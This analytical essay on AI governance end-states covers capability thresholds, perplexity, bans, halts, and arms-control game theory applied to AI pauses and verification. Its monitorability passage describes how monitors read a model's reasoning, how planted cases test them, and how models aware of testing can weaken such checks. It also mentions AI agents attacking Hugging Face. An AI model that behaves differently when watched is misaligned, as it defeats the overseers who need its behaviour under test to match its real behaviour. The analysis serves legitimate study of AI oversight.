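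He concedes that the model is very imperfect. Its main attraction is that it needs little that doesn't already exist, which matters a lot if AGI is only a few years away. On 19 November, Anthropic took a step in this direction without any treaty when it raised $81 billion in the largest initial public offering on record, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*.

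Shared ownership could also make countries less hostile to one another's projects. If a rival government's funds held 15 per cent of the leading company, that government would bear 15 per cent of the loss from destroying the company's data centres. But a share of the profits is poor compensation to a government that fears the company's products will let another country dominate it.

Shares go to people with money. The *World Inequality Report 2022* estimated that the poorer half of humanity owned about 2 per cent of global wealth, so if shares were distributed like wealth, about four billion people would own 2 per cent of AGI between them. Taxes could correct this within a country, but a villager in Malawi has no claim on American tax revenue. Shareholders also depend on the host government to respect their property. Amadori thinks there is no chance that a private company would finish building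 a superintelligence and be allowed to keep it. Wide foreign ownership would make seizure more embarrassing and expensive. That might deter a government in ordinary times, but probably not in a crisis it considered existential.

Public share ownership can even get in the way of safety. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Zvi Mowshowitz calls on Anthropic to publish the same measure of progress that OpenAI has released, but notes that securities law may make this risky for Anthropic, which is in the quiet period after its share sale until 14 December. He also notes that Anthropic told investors that its chief executive's call to slow frontier AI development does not describe the company's own release timelines.

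### Limits that move

Amodei changed his mind in 2026 about how fast AI should be developed. In 2023, he thought calls for a pause made little sense because there was so little to study. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) compares safety research on the models of that time to learning human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He now says that researchers can learn a great deal from current models, and that an extra year or two before AI reaches critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the danger. He worries that within six to twelve months, a group of AI agents like those that attacked Hugging Face could take over much of the internet.

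His September plan has three steps. First, each leading company would give outside evaluators employee-level access, as banks do with some of their regulators. Companies in democracies would then agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, with legal help from their governments. Finally, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. He would keep restricting China's access to advanced chips in the meantime, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*.

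On 30 November Amodei added principles for a law that would let an agency block the training or use of models that pass certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* notes that he gives no values for the thresholds. He also proposes that a company wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to develop the next one, except for safety work.

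The wait would slow developers most when AI is speeding up research most, which is when Amodei thinks the danger is greatest. Suppose the next generation takes twelve months of work at the current pace, and the new model would double the pace. A company that could use the model at once would finish in six months. A company that waited three months would do three months' work in that time and the remaining nine in four and a half, so it would finish six weeks later. If the new model made research ten times faster, the company would finish in just over a month without the wait and in almost four with it. Anthropic has begun with a voluntary wait of 14 days.

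Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published their own proposal a few hours after Amodei's, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). They argue that even a perfectly aligned AI could escape human control if it were vastly beyond human understanding. OpenAI therefore wants to limit how far superintelligence exceeds people. The limits could rise as safety methods improve and people become more capable, but a developer would have to show that its safeguards were good enough to pass each threshold. The company says it paused work on its most capable models in September, at a real cost, without knowing whether its competitors were being as careful. Common standards would keep a cautious company from falling behind less careful competitors.

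The strongest reason to prefer thresholds to a monopoly or a ban is that they preserve competition between developers while reducing the reward for recklessness. They also postpone decisions that nobody can make well yet. The end-state is then a procedure for moving the limit, and its results depend heavily on who runs it. OpenAI says society must decide how far superintelligence should exceed people, but doesn't say which society or how. InfoCom notes that OpenAI also doesn't say who would enforce the limits.

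A limit "relative to people" needs a definition of people's abilities. If the limit is based on a person working alone, AI has already passed it in parts of mathematics. If it is based on a person using AI, the limit rises whenever AI improves, because better AI increases that person's abilities. In NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026), Altman calls the proposal a high-level idea and says the details will matter a lot.

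### What perplexity measures

OpenAI would base its thresholds on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text it has not seen. The model reads a passage one token at a time, a token being a word or part of one, and gives a probability for each possible next token. Perplexity depends on the probabilities it gave to the tokens that actually came next. If these were p<sub>1</sub> to p<sub>N</sub>, then

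log-perplexity = −(log p<sub>1</sub> + log p<sub>2</sub> + … + log p<sub>N</sub>) / N

Suppose a model gives three successive tokens probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/2. With natural logarithms, the log-perplexity is 0.92 and the perplexity is about 2.5. This means the model's average uncertainty is the same as in a choice between about 2.5 equally likely tokens. Lower scores are better.

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the model's scores in the company's *Perplexity and Intelligence*. The table converts them into the geometric average of the probabilities that the model gave to the right tokens, assuming the scores use natural logarithms. Very low probabilities pull this average down sharply.

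| Log-perplexity | Average probability of the right token | What OpenAI saw or expects |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 (GPT-3.5) | 37% | fluent conversation |
| 0.91 (GPT-4) | 40% | useful step-by-step reasoning |
| about 0.76 | 47% | groundbreaking results in mathematics |
| 0.68 to 0.70 | 50 to 51% | further transformative abilities, not yet known |

The improvements look small, but they came with large changes in ability. Pachocki argues for the measure because it has tracked general ability for years, while ordinary tests became too easy and dropped out of use. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) gives some independent support. On certain tasks, models did no better than guessing until their prediction error fell below a particular level, which was the same for all of those tasks regardless of model size.

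Pachocki wants developers to agree on a first limit that none would cross until they reached a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring AI. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* notes that he set no value for the limit and no date.

### How the yardstick can go wrong

Perplexity describes a model at the end of pretraining, the stage in which it learns to predict huge amounts of text. Developers then train it further, for example to reason in steps, which makes it far more capable without improving its perplexity. Mowshowitz noticed that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 have similar perplexity scores, although they were released almost three years apart. A limit set just beyond GPT-4's score would have blocked the larger GPT-4.5 but allowed GPT-5.2, a later and better model.

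Scores from different companies are also hard to compare, because companies divide text into tokens differently. Suppose one company's model scores 0.80 with tokens that average four characters, and another's scores 0.95 with tokens that average five. Per character, the scores are 0.20 and 0.19, so the second model predicts better despite its worse score per token. Mustafa Suleyman, Microsoft's head of AI, suggests measuring per byte for this reason. Microsoft tested one of its models on OpenAI's evaluation text, with OpenAI's permission, and got 0.819. The two companies could compare that number directly because they use the same tokens.

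The familiar way to cheat is to train on the test and get a good score, but a company close to a limit would want a bad score, and could get one by choosing test text unlike anything in its training data. OpenAI's published scores come from its own private code, which outsiders can't check. An inspector would have to choose the text, keep it secret until the test, and confirm that the model tested was the one the company used.

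A deeper problem is that nobody knows in advance which abilities will appear at a given score. Pachocki says this was unclear in the past. Because no text is perfectly predictable, the score has a floor, but nobody knows how low it is. As models approach it, Pachocki expects smaller improvements in the score to bring larger leaps in ability, so equal steps on the scale would become steadily more dangerous.

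For these reasons OpenAI would use perplexity alongside other tests and make monitorability the condition for passing the first threshold. Monitorability is how well people, usually helped by other AI systems, can tell what a model is doing and why. At present, companies rely heavily on reading the reasoning a model writes as it works. An inspector could plant 300 cases of misbehaviour and count how many the monitors catch. If the monitors caught all 300, the inspector could be 95 per cent confident that they miss fewer than 1 per cent of such cases, provided the model behaves the same way in the test as in ordinary use. Pachocki expects models to become more aware of when people are testing them, so this assumption is getting weaker as the thresholds approach.

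Monitorability suits OpenAI's stated purpose better than perplexity does, because it measures whether people can still oversee the system and perplexity contains no information about people. If governments could agree on only one of the two, monitorability would be the better choice, though it is much harder to measure.

### Can thresholds bind?

The thresholds companies have already set for themselves are often vague. Karnofsky (2024), in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, defended this as a way to learn quickly. He compared companies' commitments to the first version of a product, which its makers expect to improve, and told critics to look at how often companies revise them and whether they resolve the open questions. This is a fair defence of a new company policy but a weak one for a limit meant to stop something dangerous, because a company under pressure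 can describe a looser limit as an improvement.

Anthropic's policy has a threshold for "dramatic acceleration" of AI research. Mowshowitz reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Ajeya Cotra of METR thinks the company has already crossed it. The company has delayed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, but Amodei presents the delay as a voluntary effort to raise standards, so it is hard to say whether the threshold changed anything.

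Mowshowitz also doubts that audits will have much force. He writes in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that companies could satisfy the letter of a reporting rule and ignore its purpose, and that Anthropic wrote one safety framework for California's law and kept another for its real decisions. Outside evaluators now work inside the companies, but he says they have less access than employees because companies want to protect their secrets. Other critics fear that the rules will work well enough to entrench today's leaders. Anthropic's earlier framework, from June, would exempt small firms by applying only to developers that train models with more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations and have either $500 million in AI revenue or $1 billion a year in research spending, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*.

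Amodei shares the doubts about self-regulation and wants an agency with legal power to block models. This would address much of the problem inside one country, but it wouldn't restrain China. Amodei says that American companies are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese ones, which roughly caps how long they can slow down without being overtaken. Eli Lifland, of the forecasting group AI Futures Project, thinks that making the risk very small will take many years (*Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier", Part 2*, 2026). He would have the United States pause AI research first, partly to show China that it is serious, and then negotiate a joint slowdown such as *AI 2040: Plan A*. If the talks failed, he would have it resume research as slowly as its lead over China allowed.

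The two men therefore disagree mostly about how much time alignment needs. If one or two years are enough, American thresholds, backed by chip controls that lengthen the lead, might provide most of that time. If alignment needs ten years, thresholds can't be an end-state unless China accepts them too.

### A permanent ban

Miotti argues in Persuasion that only an international prohibition on superintelligence would be adequate, because no foreseeable technique would let people control something vastly more capable than themselves. He quotes Amodei's estimate that researchers understand perhaps 3 per cent of what happens inside AI models. He adds that even if somebody solved alignment, a less careful company could still build superintelligence without using the solution.

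His case for feasibility rests on the supply chain. One company in Taiwan, TSMC, makes almost all of the most advanced AI chips, and one Dutch company, ASML, builds the machines TSMC needs. Large data centres use as much power as a small city and are visible from space. The Federation of American Scientists used free satellite images to follow the construction of one in the United Arab Emirates. Countries in the agreement would prevent superintelligence at home and use export controls, sanctions and shared intelligence against any outsider that tried to build it. He also thinks no country has an interest in building something that could overpower its own security forces, but that claim needs to be tested separately.

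His comparison with nuclear weapons is less encouraging than he suggests. No country has used one in war since 1945, but nine countries have them. On his own view, a ban on superintelligence might fail completely if it failed even once.

Supporters of prohibition disagree about whether it should be permanent. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to outlaw superintelligence permanently, as reported in Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026). The *Statement on Superintelligence*, which the Future of Life Institute organised in October 2025, called for a prohibition that governments could lift once there was broad scientific consensus that superintelligence would be safe and controllable, and strong public support for it. Its supporters included Susan Rice, Steve Bannon and Admiral Mike Mullen, a former chairman of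 the US Joint Chiefs of Staff. Such a coalition would probably be smaller if its members had to choose between a permanent ban and a conditional one.

A permanent ban on superintelligence is an end-state in which nobody controls superintelligence. It doesn't settle who should control the strongest AI that remains legal. Measurement would also still be difficult, because nobody can test whether a system is superintelligent before building it. Governments would have to set the limit somewhere below superintelligence, using perplexity, compute or some other measure, and would face most of the problems that thresholds have. Unlike with other thresholds, they would have promised not to move this one.

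The main objection to a ban is the benefits people would lose. Amodei, whose father died a few years before doctors learned to cure his disease, believes AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. Supporters of a ban can answer that weaker AI would still help doctors and scientists, and that the loss depends on where governments draw the line. This is a good answer if most of the medical gains would come from systems people can control, but nobody knows whether they would. A ban that could never be lifted would also fail Convergence Analysis's requirement that humanity remain able to change course.

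### Holding the line for decades

Better algorithms and chips would weaken a permanent ban or a long halt, just as they would weaken a monopoly. Miotti thinks these improvements could make monitoring impossible within a few years. The table shows why the speed of research matters, assuming that building a superintelligence would take 100,000 advanced chips today and that this number falls by the same percentage each year as algorithms and chips improve.

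| Yearly fall in chips needed | After 10 years | After 20 years | After 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | about 100 | fewer than 1 | fewer than 1 |
| 20% | about 10,700 | about 1,200 | about 120 |
| 5% | about 59,900 | about 35,800 | about 21,500 |

Satellites can find 20,000 chips and the power station that feeds them, but not a hundred chips in an ordinary office. If the number of chips needed for a training run fell at the fastest rate, a ban on large runs would become unenforceable within about a decade, unless governments also restricted research on algorithms and the making of better chips. Restricting research would mean controlling what scientists publish and perhaps what they work on, and many people who would accept inspections of data centres would reject that.

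A supporter of prohibition can reply that the fastest rate comes from an industry that spends hundreds of billions of dollars on improvement, and that a ban would remove most of the reason to spend it. That seems right for chip factories, which are expensive and easy to see. Algorithms are a greater worry, because a small group can improve them with modest equipment, and AI systems still legal under the ban might do much of the research.

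### A halt with a condition

MIRI separates the ability to stop from the decision to stop. The Off Switch is the legal, technical and institutional machinery that would let governments monitor and restrict dangerous AI work whenever they chose. It would include a chip register, security for model weights and an emergency plan. The Halt is a worldwide moratorium on frontier AI that would last until the field had justified confidence that progress could resume without catastrophic risk. Barnett and Scher say reaching that point might take decades.

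Building the Off Switch first has a political advantage, because even a government that sees no need for a halt may want to be able to stop terrorists or a rival's project. An Off Switch could also support thresholds or Buterin's emergency cut in compute. But governments might build it and never agree to use it. Miotti wrote in September, in *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*, that governments should not wait for another warning shot.

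Amodei calls stopping AI development infeasible and undesirable. He argues that authoritarian states must not develop powerful AI first, that the benefits are great, and that he believes companies can build AI safely. The worry about authoritarian states would largely disappear if China halted too and inspectors could confirm it. Mowshowitz wants him to say whether he would support an indefinite pause that included everyone. If he wouldn't, his disagreement with MIRI is about benefits and safety, and better verification won't resolve it.

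Barnett and Scher rate the risks of misuse, war and loss of control under the Off Switch and Halt as low, and the risk of locking in something bad as medium. One drawback they list is that it is not a complete strategy. In end-state terms, a halt is a transitional regime. It specifies when development may resume but not who may resume it. The first country allowed to resume would have an enormous advantage, so the parties would argue about their relative positions as well as the evidence.

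A halt might also never produce the confidence needed to lift it. Amodei's remark about bacteria applies here too. Researchers could spend years studying the models that exist when the halt begins, and learn a great deal, but still not know how a much more capable system would behave. If they could find out only by building somewhat stronger systems under supervision, governments would have to allow that work in at least one place. The people running that site would then have the same monopoly as the staff of MAGIC, and other countries would need a way to tell whether the site's staff were reporting what they found.

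## Testing stability with the concepts of nuclear arms control

Every candidate end-state relies on people keeping rules they could break, such as a rule that staff at a single permitted research site report honestly. An arrangement that collapses after a few years is only a transitional regime. Nuclear strategists faced the same problem in the late 1950s, when two hostile governments could each destroy the other. Their concepts help predict where an AI arrangement is likely to fail.

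### What arms control was for

The economist Thomas Schelling and the political scientist Morton Halperin set out much of the theory of arms control in *Strategy and Arms Control* (1961). They wanted arms control to make war less likely, to reduce the political and economic costs of preparing for it, and to limit its scope and violence if it came (summarised in Larsen and Wirtz, *Arms Control and Cooperative Security*, 2009). They did not treat having fewer weapons as an aim in itself, and would have accepted more weapons of a kind that made surprise attack less tempting.

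An AI treaty can cut compute and still make the situation less stable. Suppose two countries agree to halve their chips, and each moves the rest into a single data centre to make inspection easier. They would spend less, but each could cripple the other's AI industry with one strike.

Schelling (2005), in *Reciprocal Measures for Arms Stabilization*, first published in 1960, wrote that the two sides' common interest "does not depend on trust and good faith". He thought they might understand each other better if they admitted their distrust, as ancient rulers did when they exchanged hostages. He also noted that the United States and the Soviet Union had stopped testing nuclear weapons without a signed agreement, because each expected the other to resume if it did.

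### The reciprocal fear of surprise attack

Schelling (1958) asked in *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack* whether two rational sides' fears of being attacked could build on one another until they fought a war that neither wanted. In his best-known example, a householder goes downstairs at night with a gun and meets an armed burglar. Both would be happy for the burglar to leave, but each may shoot because he thinks the other is about to, and each knows the other is thinking the same.

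He answered that they usually wouldn't if both sides knew the basic risks. Suppose peace is worth 1 to each side, a successful surprise attack 0.5, being attacked by surprise −0.5, and a simultaneous attack 0. Each side also has some known chance of attacking through error or madness. With these values, a side does better by holding back as long as the other's chance of such an attack is below 50 per cent. If that is true of both, each knows the other has no reason to strike first, and the spiral never starts. If the chance is above 50 per cent for either side, both attack at once.

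When two governments depend on imperfect warning systems, each one's fear can increase the other's. A government that grows more worried about an attack will act on weaker evidence that one has begun. This makes it more likely to respond to a false alarm, which gives the other government good reason to lower its own standard of evidence. Reports of a covert project, meaning AI development hidden from the other parties to an agreement, could have the same effect. If Washington were prepared to resume its own development because of one ambiguous satellite image, Beijing would have to be ready to resume on even weaker evidence.

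Strategists distinguish crisis stability, in which no side gains by striking first in a crisis, from arms-race stability, in which no side gains by building up quickly. An arrangement can have one without the other. Missile submarines, for example, are hard to find, so they reduce the temptation to strike first, but they don't stop either side from building more.

Low limits can be less stable than high ones. If two countries may each have 2,000 advanced chips, one that hides another 10,000 has six times as many as its rival. If the limit is a million, the same hidden stock adds 1 per cent. Breakout means abandoning an agreed limit to gain a lead before the others can respond. It is easier from a low limit, so a near-total ban needs much better inspection than a generous ceiling.

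All this assumes that fear is the main cause of war, an assumption the political scientist Robert Jervis questioned in *Arms Control, Stability, and Causes of War*. He contrasted 1914, when many historians think threats and insecurity produced a war, with 1939, when British conciliation failed to prevent one. Reassuring an aggressive state may do harm. He also observed that arms control progressed most when Gorbachev was liberalising the Soviet Union, which suggests that the adversary's character mattered more than ingenious treaty design. Applied to AI, his distinction is between a rival that races because it fears coming second and one that wants to dominate, though both might build identical data centres.

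Even Schelling did not always recommend stability. *Strategic Stability and Its Limits* (Gavin, 2026) describes a memo he sent to President Kennedy during the Berlin crisis of 1961, advising him to plan any use of nuclear weapons as a "war of nerve", using strikes to frighten Moscow with the risk of something worse. Paul Nitze, then a senior Pentagon official, later objected that each side would answer with a larger strike until one launched everything. Governments might exploit an AI agreement similarly, for example by threatening to leave it unless they got their way over Taiwan. Colby, who says he wants "strategic stability" with China, co-edited a 2013 book on the concept, so he presumably knows these arguments.

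### How much trust restraint needs

The trust dilemma that Katzke and Futerman described is one case of a general rule for how confident a government must be before it makes sense to hold back. Two states each choose whether to race. The table gives one state's payoffs, and the other's are the same with the roles reversed.

| | The rival holds back | The rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Hold back | R = 10 | S = 0 |
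| Race | T = 8 | P = 3 |

R is the value of joint restraint, T of racing alone, P of joint racing, and S of being left behind. Let p be the probability, in the government's own judgement, that its rival will hold back. Holding back is then worth pR + (1 − p)S on average, and racing is worth pT + (1 − p)P. Holding back is at least as good when

p ≥ (P − S) / ((R − T) + (P − S))

P − S is what a government loses by holding back while its rival races, and R − T is what it loses by racing while its rival holds back. With the numbers in the table, the threshold is 3 / (2 + 3), or 60 per cent. Verification, which means checking that parties keep an agreement, could raise S to 2 by giving the government that held back an earlier warning that its rival is racing. The threshold would then fall to 1 / (2 + 1), or 33 per cent.

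Early warning also makes racing less rewarding. Suppose that whenever inspectors catch a cheater in time, the other state resumes development and both get the joint-racing value of 3. If inspectors have a two in three chance of catching a cheater in time, S rises from 0 to 2 and T falls from 8 to about 4.7. The threshold is then about 16 per cent, which even quite suspicious governments might reach.

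If T is greater than R, the game is a prisoner's dilemma, and no amount of trust is enough to justify restraint in a single round. Better inspection can still help by reducing the expected reward for cheating. If T is 12 and the chance of detection is d, that reward is 12 − 9d, which falls below 10 once d exceeds 22 per cent. Above that level, restraint depends on trust again. With a two in three chance of detection, the trust threshold is 20 per cent.

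Repetition is the other classic remedy. Suppose cheating can be detected only after a round ends, and both states then race in every later round. With T at 12, restraint is still the better choice if each round has more than about a 22 per cent chance of being followed by another. But a state that cheated on AI might gain a decisive strategic advantage, leaving no later round in which to punish it. According to an analysis in War on the Rocks, a national security publication, some nuclear agreements rested partly on both sides' acceptance of parity and mutual vulnerability, and a race that might produce a lasting monopoly may offer no such basis for restraint.

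### Catching a breakout in time

Detection is useful only if the other parties can notice a breakout, decide what to do and carry out a response before the cheater completes it. If a covert project needs twelve months to build a dangerous system, and the others need three months to notice, one to decide and three to respond, they finish with five months to spare. If better algorithms cut the project to six months, the others would still need seven and would finish a month too late.

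The average time to detection can be misleading. Suppose inspectors have a 30 per cent chance of finding the project in any given month, so that they take a little over three months on average. They must find it by the end of month eight to leave time for a decision and a response. The chance that they miss it in all eight months is 0.7<sup>8</sup>, or about 6 per cent, which is high when failure could lead to permanent defeat or extinction.

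The decision may well be the weakest step. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), a sceptical American think tank, argues that Washington is usually reluctant to call out violations or act on them because it wants to protect the arms control process. In 1983, American intelligence discovered that the Soviet Union was building a radar near Krasnoyarsk in breach of the 1972 treaty on missile defences. Moscow did not admit the breach until 1989. The radar gave nobody a decisive advantage in those six years, but a twelve-month AI project would have finished long before they ended. Governments could shorten this step by agreeing in advance which findings trigger which responses, but this could commit them to acting on a mistaken finding.

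The response must also either stop the cheater, for example by cutting off its chips, or begin from a position closer to the goal than the cheater did. If the cheater began in month one and the others restart from the same position in month five, they will finish four months behind, and nobody knows whether that lead would be harmless or decisive. The informal moratorium on nuclear tests shows the value of readiness. The Soviet Union ended it in September 1961 with a long series of tests that it had prepared in advance, and the United States did not resume testing in the atmosphere until the following April.

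### The debate on abolishing nuclear weapons

If every party needs to be ready to restart, a halt on AI begins to resemble a world in which countries have dismantled their nuclear weapons but still know how to make them. People have argued about that world for decades, and their debate is the nearest precedent for judging an end-state before reaching it. The debate revived in 2007, when four senior American statesmen, including Henry Kissinger, endorsed abolishing nuclear weapons in the Wall Street Journal.

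Schelling (2009), in *A world without nuclear weapons?*, complained that hardly anybody had asked why such a world would be safer. He thought the useful question was how many weapons a government could produce, and by when, rather than simply whether it has the bomb. Switzerland, he wrote, has no army to speak of today but could have one tomorrow. The United States took about five years to build its first two bombs, but he guessed that India, which had already made some, might need only a few weeks. He added that enough plutonium for a bomb would fit in the freezing compartment of his refrigerator.

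Schelling then imagined a major war, or the approach of one, in a world without nuclear weapons. Every responsible government would assume that the others were rebuilding their weapons and would hurry to do the same. The first to finish might bomb its enemies' laboratories, or demand that they admit inspectors and surrender. Governments would therefore keep plans to rebuild at short notice and a list of targets for pre-emptive attack. "Every crisis would be a nuclear crisis", he wrote, and he preferred the existing quiet among the nuclear powers. He cited a 2008 paper by the political scientist Charles Glaser, *The Instability of Small Numbers Revisited*, as one of the few to question the goal of abolition. Glaser also worried about races to rebuild, because a few hidden or hastily built weapons matter far more when nobody else has any.

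The writer Jonathan Schell had defended the opposite view, which he called weaponless deterrence, in *The Abolition* (1984). Countries would give up their warheads but keep the ability to make new ones, so anyone who cheated would soon face rebuilt arsenals and gain nothing. Variants of the idea spread among strategists, and the Hudson Institute mentions a RAND study that discussed "virtual abolition" in 1993. Abolition would then preserve deterrence. Because rebuilding would take weeks or months, people would have time to change their minds, and nobody could start a nuclear war by accident within hours.

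Schelling's objection is that the extra time may be dangerous if one side expects to use it better. Suppose country A can rebuild in four weeks and country B in eight. For a month, A can threaten B and B can't retaliate. If both need six weeks, and their workshops are too dispersed for a few bombs to destroy them all, neither gains much by going first. The dispute is therefore mainly about whether governments could make their rebuilding capacities equal and hard to destroy, and keep them that way for decades. Schelling was sceptical, and noted that separating warheads from missiles gives an attacker more points at which to disable the weapon. But he thought a crash "rearmament agreement" might help, with all sides rebuilding small arsenals together under the existing inspection system.

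Michael O'Hanlon (Brookings, 2012) takes a position between the two. He doesn't oppose abolition but wants the treaty to contain clear rules on how the major powers could rearm after a violation. Similar rules would improve an AI halt. They could specify which laboratories may restart, with how much compute and under whose inspection, so that a scare leads to a joint resumption instead of a race. Without them, several countries would have idle chips, stored model weights and experienced engineers, and each would be wondering who could restart fastest.

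The precedent weakens the case for an AI halt less than it first appears to. Schelling was comparing nuclear abolition with a deterrent relationship that had lasted for decades, and he expected no new arms race. That expectation now looks wrong, as China has since more than doubled its arsenal. An AI halt would replace a race to build something new, so even a nervous halt might be better.

### The price of being watched

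Governments have seldom agreed to the inspections that arms control needs. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2020) ask why rivals build up arms when they could agree on the same balance of power at lower cost. They argue that an agreement needs enough monitoring to show that each side is complying, but not so much that it endangers the side being monitored. Information that proves compliance often also reveals to an enemy what to attack and how. They find evidence of this trade-off in Iraq after the Gulf War, among the great powers between the world wars, and between the superpowers in the Cold War.

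Suppose a Chinese inspector needs to know whether an American data centre is training a model above an agreed limit. The simplest method is to inspect the code, data and computers, but this would also reveal the company's best algorithms, which military projects share the building, and where the cooling system is. If China needs to see more than America can safely show, no agreement is possible, even though both would prefer one.

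Politics can shift those limits. Vaynman argues in a later book that uncertainty after a change of leader, or during unrest, can make agreement possible. Rivals that had relied on informal understandings may sign a lightly monitored treaty as a hedge. Those that had expected the other side to cheat may be willing to try an agreement with a new leader, but insist on intensive inspection. This helps explain how agreements begin, but an end-state must also last through later changes of leader.

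### Guarantees built into chips

A more durable way out of the trade-off would be to prove as much while revealing less. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) describes a small processor attached to each AI chip, inside a casing that disables the device if somebody tampers with it. The processor could confirm that a chip had not taken part in a training run above the limit without disclosing what the chip had been used for. It could also block forbidden work.

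Rival governments would have to trust the processor. Aarne and Petrie mention suspicions that the US National Security Agency planted subtle weaknesses in two American encryption standards. They suggest that countries could design the device together and justify every design choice to one another. If that proves too difficult, each bloc could build its own version of the processor, and the chip would contain both and lock whenever their answers differed. A country outside both blocs could rely on the result unless the blocs colluded. Aarne and Petrie think doubling the processors might raise the extra cost from perhaps 5 per cent of the chip's price to 10 per cent, which governments could probably accept.

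Inspectors could take apart a random sample of finished devices to look for sabotage. If they examine one device in a thousand, their chance of catching at least one of n compromised devices is 1 − 0.999<sup>n</sup>.

| Compromised devices | Chance of catching at least one |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% |
| 100 | about 10% |
| 1,000 | 63% |
| 5,000 | 99% |

Sampling therefore works much better against a secret training run, which needs thousands of chips, than against theft of a model, which may need only one compromised device. Aarne and Petrie also list ways to cheat that avoid the devices, such as making advanced chips in secret or stockpiling ordinary ones. Their scheme would register chip factories and large data centres, and they expect national intelligence agencies to keep looking for violations.

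Older chips without the processor are a problem at first. If the world's total computing power doubled every year, today's chips would make up an eighth of the total after three years, and cheating with them would matter less. A freeze on chip production would keep their share from shrinking, so governments that want a freeze should probably require the processors well before it starts.

### When self-interest favours a moratorium

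Inspection and trust affect whether governments can keep a bargain, but governments must also want one. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models when a moratorium on superintelligence would serve a state's own interest. Two of its seven co-authors, including Aguirre, work for the Future of Life Institute.

In the model, a front-runner and a laggard each choose to pause or to race. Winning safely is worth 1, and losing safely is worth 1 − W, where W is the winner's advantage. W is 1 if the winner takes everything and 0 if the loser does equally well. An uncontrolled superintelligence does harm C to each state, whichever one built it. A state that races has a safety level s of 0.85, which means a 15 per cent chance of catastrophe if it wins, and a state that pauses has a safety level of 1. Racing makes a state more likely to win, by an amount that depends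 on σ, the uncertainty about the technology. The last variable is the gap in capability between the two states.

Let q be a state's chance of losing when both states make the same choice, and let B = (1 − s)/σ be the boost from racing. A state does better by pausing alongside a rival that pauses when

C ≥ W/(1 − s) × (1 − e<sup>−B</sup>) × q − 1

and it does better by pausing even against a rival that races when

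C ≥ sW/(1 − s) × (e<sup>B</sup> − 1) × q − 1

If the two states are equally capable, q is 0.5. With W = 1 and σ = 0.1, B is 1.5, and the first threshold is 6.67 × 0.78 × 0.5 − 1, or about 1.6. This means a joint pause is stable if catastrophe is at least 1.6 times as bad as victory is good. The table gives both thresholds for equally capable states under the three pairs of values that Roussel and colleagues plot.

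| Winner's advantage (W) | Uncertainty (σ) | Pause if the rival pauses | Pause even if the rival races |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | C ≥ 1.6 | C ≥ 8.9 |
| 1 | 0.2 | C ≥ 0.8 | C ≥ 2.2 |
| 0.7 | 0.1 | C ≥ 0.8 | C ≥ 5.9 |

Pausing becomes easier when victory is worth less or when nobody is sure how to build superintelligence. The thresholds divide the possibilities into four strategic worlds. For equal states in the table's first row, a C below 1.6 puts them in Preemption, where both race because each fears the other's lead more than a catastrophe. Between 1.6 and 8.9 they are in Trust, where a joint pause and a joint race are both stable and the outcome depends on what each state expects the other to do. Above 8.9 they are in Safe Harmony, where both pause without needing any assurance.

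Subversion occurs only when the gap between the two states is wide. If the front-runner would win 95 per cent of races in which both states made the same choice, it can pause whatever the laggard does. But the laggard gains so much from cutting corners that it races unless C is at least 3.9. In this model, a large American lead could therefore make Washington more willing to pause and Beijing less willing.

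The earlier rule can be applied to the Trust world because the model supplies values for R, T, P and S. If C is 2, equal states in the table's first row each need about 79 per cent confidence that the other will pause. This falls to 48 per cent if C is 3 and 20 per cent if C is 5. Persuading governments that losing control would be terrible can therefore partly substitute for persuading them to trust each other.

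The result is sensitive to the 15 per cent risk, which Roussel and colleagues base on surveys of AI researchers. An official who thinks that racing gives the same boost with only a 1 per cent risk would join a pause only if they considered a catastrophe about 38 times as bad as victory is good. Many people would say that extinction is far worse than that, but a leader who expects to win and sees loss of control as a damaging accident might not consider it that bad. Roussel and colleagues take public polls, expert statements and new safety institutes as signs that governments are coming to see a catastrophe as worse. This is fairly weak evidence about the two men who matter most, and Trump's remark in September about not putting on brakes suggests the opposite.

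A pause in this model also differs from a ban. If both states pause, one of them still eventually wins safely, and each has an equal chance of being the winner. A permanent ban would remove that chance and change the thresholds. Roussel and colleagues acknowledge other simplifications, including a single round, two players, and a race that stops when somebody wins. They expect that adding countries would shrink the range in which pausing is rational. Their model refutes the claim that racing must always be in a state's interest, but it can't show which of the four worlds the United States and China are in.

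### Where the analogy with nuclear weapons fails

Unlike warheads, software can be copied. A country that steals a finished model's weights can have a powerful system running within days if it has the chips, so the twelve months in the timing rule apply only to a cheater who starts from scratch. Leads also shrink quickly without theft. Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, notes that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems fell from 9 per cent to 2 per cent in thirteen months. Fast diffusion makes a decisive lead less likely, which weakens the temptation to cheat, but it also brings more countries within reach of a breakout, so an agreement between two governments may cover too few of them.

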